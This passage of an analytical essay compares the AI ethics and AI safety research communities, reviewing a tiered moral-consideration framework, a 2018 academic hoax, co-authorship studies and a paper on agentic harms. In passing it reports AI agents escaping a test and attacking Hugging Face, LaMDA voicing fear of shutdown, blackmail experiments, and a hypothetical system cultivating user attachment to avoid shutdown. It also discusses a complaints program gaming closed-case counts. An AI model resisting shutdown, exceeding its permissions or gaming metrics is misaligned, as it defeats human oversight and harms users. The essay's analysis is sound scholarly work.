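The framework has four principles. Moral consideration arises from relationships and does not require proof of an inner life. It should be proportional to a system's ability to take part in a relationship. It comes in degrees. It must also take account of the energy, water and minerals that the system consumes. Four tiers put the principles into practice:

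| Tier | Interaction | Examples | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool use | Calculators, search engines | The usual duties of designers to users |
| 1 | Instrumental relation | Recommendation algorithms, code assistants | Telling users that the system adapts to them, and how |
| 2 | Affective relation | Google's LaMDA chatbot | Holding designers accountable for users' emotional bonds |
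| 3 | Deep relational bond | The companion apps Replika and Character.ai | Moral consideration in proportion to the bond |

A system moves up the tiers as it gains features such as lasting memory, a consistent personality and the ability to match a user's mood. The tiers therefore measure how deep a relationship a product is likely to create, and they seem well suited to that. A regulator who treated Replika like a calculator would overlook the relationships people form with it. In one survey that Pasandi and Pasandi cite, 1,006 students who used Replika were lonelier than typical populations but felt that it gave them a lot of support.

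But the tiers do not measure a system's aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were writing code and had no user to befriend, so they would belong in one of the two lowest tiers. In a footnote, Pasandi and Pasandi compare verifying consciousness with verifying aligned values, since nobody can observe either directly. They can protect the user without deciding whether a system is conscious, but an engineer who set aside the question of its aims would have no way to tell a loyal agent from a deceptive one.

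The framework is more useful where a system resists people by winning them over. In 2022, LaMDA told the Google engineer Blake Lemoine that it was afraid of being turned off. After months of daily conversations, he said publicly that it was sentient, and Google later fired him. LaMDA was probably not pursuing any plan, but Lemoine became its advocate even though he was a trained engineer. Hinton expects an AI to exploit the same weakness in whoever guards the kill switch. An assessment like the one Pasandi and Pasandi propose could warn a company not to give that job to someone who talks to the system every day.

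The top tier could make the same weakness worse. If a system earns moral consideration by forming deep bonds with its users, a system trying to avoid shutdown could strengthen its claim by getting users attached to it. Pasandi and Pasandi justify the tier mainly by the user's vulnerability, so they could avoid this problem by saying that the consideration is owed only to the user.

### The 2018 hoax

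Critics who think feminist theory has nothing sensible to offer on superintelligence can point to *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, a manuscript intended as nonsense. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote it under the name of an invented scholar, Stephanie Moore, as one of a series of fake papers with which they hoped to show that journals would publish incoherent theory if it attacked whiteness, maleness and science. The manuscript presents the fear of superintelligence as powerful white men's fear that a machine will dominate them as they have dominated others. It attributes the danger to the "masculine imaginary" that such men build into AI, and recommends feminist ways of knowing as the cure. In their summary, the hoaxers add that AI should be "given control over humanity", but that claim is hard to find in the manuscript, which attacks plans to put a single superintelligence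 in charge.

The hoaxers submitted the paper to *Feminist Theory*. According to the decision letter of 17 July 2018, which they published, two reviewers thought it "a strong piece", and the journal invited a revised version. The only comments attached to the letter were to shorten the paper and follow the journal's requirements. The journal never accepted the paper, which the hoaxers list as still under review after the first round.

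If the letter is complete, the reviewers did a poor job, because the manuscript asserts without evidence that people's attempts to control a superintelligence would teach it to dominate. But the account comes from the hoaxers, who did not send similar nonsense to journals in other fields for comparison. Computer science conferences have also accepted nonsense. In 2014, the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 computer-generated papers from their conference proceedings, and this did not discredit the field.

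The hoax also raises at least one reasonable question. Boghossian and colleagues targeted an early paper in which Émile Torres, later Gebru's co-author on TESCREAL, imagined a friendly superintelligence governing the world for everyone's benefit. Their invented scholar asks whether such a ruler would be benevolent or merely paternalistic. Seven years later, people could ask the same question about Hinton's proposal.

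## Research that joins AI ethics and AI safety

Hinton and the feminist writers who criticised his maternal metaphor discussed the same proposal in separate interviews and articles. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety also seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how often they do in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

### How far apart the two communities are

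They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "power-seeking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety (2,874 papers), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609).

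Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83 per cent of the links were between authors in the same community. They describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or on ethics, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had keywords from both fields. They don't make clear how they counted these authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, when calculating the 83 per cent. Some may have been matched to both fields only because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", which a paper on fair lending could easily contain.

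The most quoted finding is that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. Roytburg and Miller kept that wording in the abstract when they published the study in July 2026, but their results concern authors. They measured routes through co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana can reach Chloe in two steps through Ben. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same people, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so a few prolific people connect most of this network, whatever they work on.

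The distances between researchers also only partly support the talk of a schism. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. The share was lower still for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 per cent, so by this measure they are further from one another than from safety researchers.

Co-authorship counts measure only direct collaboration, so they miss a safety researcher who regularly reads fairness papers and changes her tests because of them. They also give large teams a lot of weight, since one paper with 22 authors creates 231 pairs of co-authors. The study also leaves out journals and preprints, and safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints.

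The subjects of the papers are separate evidence of a divide. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. About 78 per cent of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 per cent of safety papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that most research on bias counts as ethics under their definitions, so they also checked which words the abstracts used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety.

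They also report that only 28 of the safety papers dealt with catastrophic risks. That count is too low, because they included only four topics, such as scheming and biological weapons, and left out 113 papers on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Many researchers study that problem because they fear losing control of such systems.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

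Two papers by different people can still discuss the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, therefore looked at what the papers say about the other field. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk had already rejected the separation of social from existential dangers. The two researchers collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, including preprints. A language model read the papers and scored each from 1 to 4 on two scales. One measured how directly the paper engages with the other field's positions, and the other measured how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

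| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |

In radical confrontation, authors try to discredit the other field, for example by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI systems overestimate what those systems can do. In compartmentalised coexistence, authors discuss both fields' concerns without examining how they interact. In critical bridging, authors work on a shared problem and acknowledge where the fields disagree.

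Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. An engineer who writes about a fault in an image classifier may have no reason to discuss AI ethics. They don't compare the 95 per cent with the figure for any other pair of neighbouring fields, so it is hard to know whether that figure is unusual. The differences between the two fields are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, and safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields. Forty per cent of safety papers mentioned the other field, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers, though mostly in passing.

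Despite their disputes, AI ethics and AI safety researchers share many problems. Both want to know how a system reached its output, whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim, where training data came from, and how to find out what people value. Their reasons often differ. An ethics researcher may want an explanation of an output so that a rejected rental applicant can appeal, while a safety researcher may want one to check whether the model is pursuing a hidden aim.

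Joint work includes little engineering, however. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. Only six papers that engaged with the other field considered whether many AI systems could be dangerous together when each seemed safe alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh finished collecting papers in July 2025, a year before hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

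### A joint paper on agents

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) presented safety researchers' concerns at FAccT, one of the two main AI ethics conferences. Its 22 authors include David Krueger, and some received money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders.

They avoid the question of whether an AI system is or isn't an agent. Instead they name four features that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, and say that it becomes more agentic as it gains more of them:

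- **Underspecification.** People give the system a goal without saying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact.** Its actions affect the world without a person approving them first.
- **Goal-directedness.** It behaves as though its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning.** Its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions about the distant future.

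The complaints program has much of the first three. The developers never specified how it should close cases, it replies to customers without anyone's approval, and it acts as though only the number of closed cases mattered. But it treats each case separately, so it hardly plans. It would be more agentic if it began to discourage customers this month so that fewer would bring difficult problems next month. A factory robot can run for weeks without an operator and still have little agency in this sense, because it does only what its makers intended, and only inside the factory.

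Chan and colleagues knew that many ethics researchers distrust the word "agency". Some call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build the systems and the badly paid workers who label the data. Chan and colleagues strongly share the concern about these hidden people but do not dismiss AI agency. They argue that anyone who thinks it impossible will never notice when people are giving up their own agency to a machine. They also reject the assumption that developers fully control their systems, since training can produce behaviour that nobody specified.

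They separate agency from responsibility so that the makers of AI agents remain responsible. In the same way, an employer may be liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone, even though the employee acted on his own. The comparison is a good one, and it gives ethics researchers a reason to want safety research. Negligent hiring usually requires that the employer knew, or should have known, that the employee was dangerous, so research that predicts what agents may do makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a victim can also sue the employee but can't sue an AI agent. This only increases the need for the company to pay.

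Chan and colleagues draw the harms they predict from both fields. A recommendation system that plans ahead has an incentive to change what its users want, because users with more predictable tastes are easier to keep watching. Power could also pass from people to machines if separate groups each hand over a few decisions, or it could concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite". Chan and colleagues also warn about badly chosen rewards and power-seeking, though their evidence for power-seeking was slight. In one experiment, more reward-based training made a language model more likely to express a desire for wealth or an objection to being switched off. They cautioned that expressing a desire is different from acting on it. The blackmail experiments and the Hugging Face intrusion have since provided evidence about actions.

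They also answer two objections from ethics researchers. One is that many AI systems don't work, so companies won't trust them with much. They reply that companies already sell faulty systems because of hype and investment, and that the failures harm marginalised people most. The other objection is that preparing for more agentic systems makes them seem inevitable. They reply that someone can campaign to ban a system while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. This answer is reasonable, though a company could cite the study as proof that the problem is under control.

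Their remedies include "reward reports", which document what a system appears to be optimising. A reward report on the complaints program would have shown the managers that the program was maximising closed cases rather than solved ones. They also suggest that regulators set a threshold of agency and ban systems above it from sectors such as energy, health care or the military. A regulator would first have to decide how to combine the four features. A system that plans for months but needs approval for every action may be safer than one that acts instantly without planning, and a single score could hide the difference. A limit on deployment would not have applied to the July intrusion, because the agents escaped from a test.

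Some later work continues theirs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which Chan wrote with different co-authors, examines ways to track agents, including identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and considers what these would mean for privacy and the concentration of power. Krueger later co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, which develops the idea that people could hand over power bit by bit. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how software developers supervise their agents, also cites the 2023 paper, though a citation alone doesn't show much influence.

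### The case for joining

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) thinks that the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings, such as the belief that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and money. He argues that if there must be a conflict, ethics and safety researchers should join forces against the accelerationists.

Publication figures give him some support. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all accepted papers did not fall, though by 2025 their share at the general machine-learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2 per cent. However, conferences can accept more papers every year, while a senator's time is limited. Häggström's alliance also doesn't need joint research, since two groups can support the same bill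 on reporting AI incidents without reading each other's papers.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) worry that when people sort themselves into two camps, opinions that fit neither get lost, and each camp loses its "surprising validators", people trusted by one side who vouch for something the other side says. For instance, when Gebru treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a serious offence, she could persuade readers who would have ignored the same judgement from METR. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps distrust the companies' commitment to responsible AI and support many of the same policies. But they think one of the main disagreements is factual, about how likely AI is to escape human control. More civil debate won't settle that disagreement, though it may help people look at the evidence together.

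In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition that would remove the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. Research would belong to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. An audit of tenant screening would then be safety research, just like a test for blackmail. They think that many safety researchers already accept this definition in principle but act as though only future catastrophes counted. They describe this mismatch using the feminist philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people think they are using, and an operative concept, which actually guides what they do. They also ask which concept of safety it would be best to have.

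The definition would have practical effects if companies adopted it. According to Silva and Oduro, most leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company must act on dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. But the definition gives no guidance on how to divide a budget. Harding and Kirk-Giannini sensibly want people to judge each effort on its merits, but people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe will also disagree about the merits.

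The best reason for joint research is that one field's safeguards can cause harm that the other field studies. Developers filter toxic language to make models safer, but several studies have found that such filters harm speakers of African American English, among others. Silva and Oduro found that these studies were framed as ethics, so an engineer who reads only safety research could install a filter without ever learning whom it harms. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the fields can also share methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model could help an auditor find the source of a bias, and ethics researchers' experience of consulting the public could inform decisions about which values a model should follow.

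### The case for staying apart

Joining the fields could dilute both. Suppose a foundation gives 6 million dollars a year to research on catastrophic risk and 4 million to research on discrimination, then merges them into a single safety programme worth 10 million. Two years later, research on discrimination gets 1 million. Separate budgets would have made the cut visible, but now the foundation can truthfully report that its spending on safety hasn't changed. The same could happen to research on catastrophic risk if the programme's managers preferred projects with results they could announce soon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this danger. They want the fields to work on particular problems together, and don't recommend merging the communities or their philosophies.

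Companies could also take advantage of a merger of the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that in compartmentalised coexistence, people may invoke the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do. A company with one department for "responsible AI" could point to its fairness report when asked about escaping agents. Confrontation can be useful because critics outside a company are harder to co-opt. Gebru's attack on OpenAI's first announcement drew attention to a question of responsibility that a joint statement might have softened. Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind as one of her employers, so readers may want to ask who benefits from cooperation, though this doesn't make her proposal wrong.

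The two fields' remedies also sometimes conflict. Computer scientists have proved that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the use of computing power to slow the growth of agency, but admit that this would create serious privacy risks. A log that lets investigators reconstruct what an agent did may also record what its users asked about their health. Joint research can reveal such trade-offs and perhaps make them less severe, but someone still has to decide how to balance privacy against safety.

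Some disagreements are about whether to build the system at all. A tenants' union that wants to ban automated screening has good reason not to help make the software more reliable, since that would make it harder to ban. Someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence may refuse to help a laboratory test it. These people can exchange evidence with those who want to repair the system, but it would be a mistake to push them into a joint programme.

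On balance, the case for joint work on particular problems is much stronger than the case for merging the two fields. An engineer testing a toxicity filter needs to know about dialects, and a lawyer holding a company responsible for its agents needs to know what the company could have foreseen, but neither needs to join the other's field.

### Feminists who take catastrophe seriously

The feminist scholars Drage and McInerney don't dismiss existential risk, but they accept less of the case for it than most safety researchers do. Their criticism of the pause letter was more about which harms count as existential than about systems escaping control. A person can also accept that a catastrophe could happen without accepting that misalignment would cause it.

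Silva and Oduro use Wynter's work to argue that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic, given slavery, colonialism and the deaths that societies still accept. They object to what safety researchers leave out, but they don't try to show that AI systems can't escape human control. Someone could therefore agree with everything they write about race and still think a loss of control is likely.

Roytburg and Miller, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, mapped the divide by sorting papers by their content, not their authors' politics, so neither study shows how many feminist scholars hold that combination of views. Labels are also a poor guide, because Chan and colleagues ask who gains power from agentic systems and whom their failures hurt, much as Klein and D'Ignazio would, but don't call their paper feminist.

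A feminist could come to expect an AI catastrophe without giving up her politics. Klein and D'Ignazio already demand evaluation before release, and expecting a catastrophe would give her another reason to demand it too.
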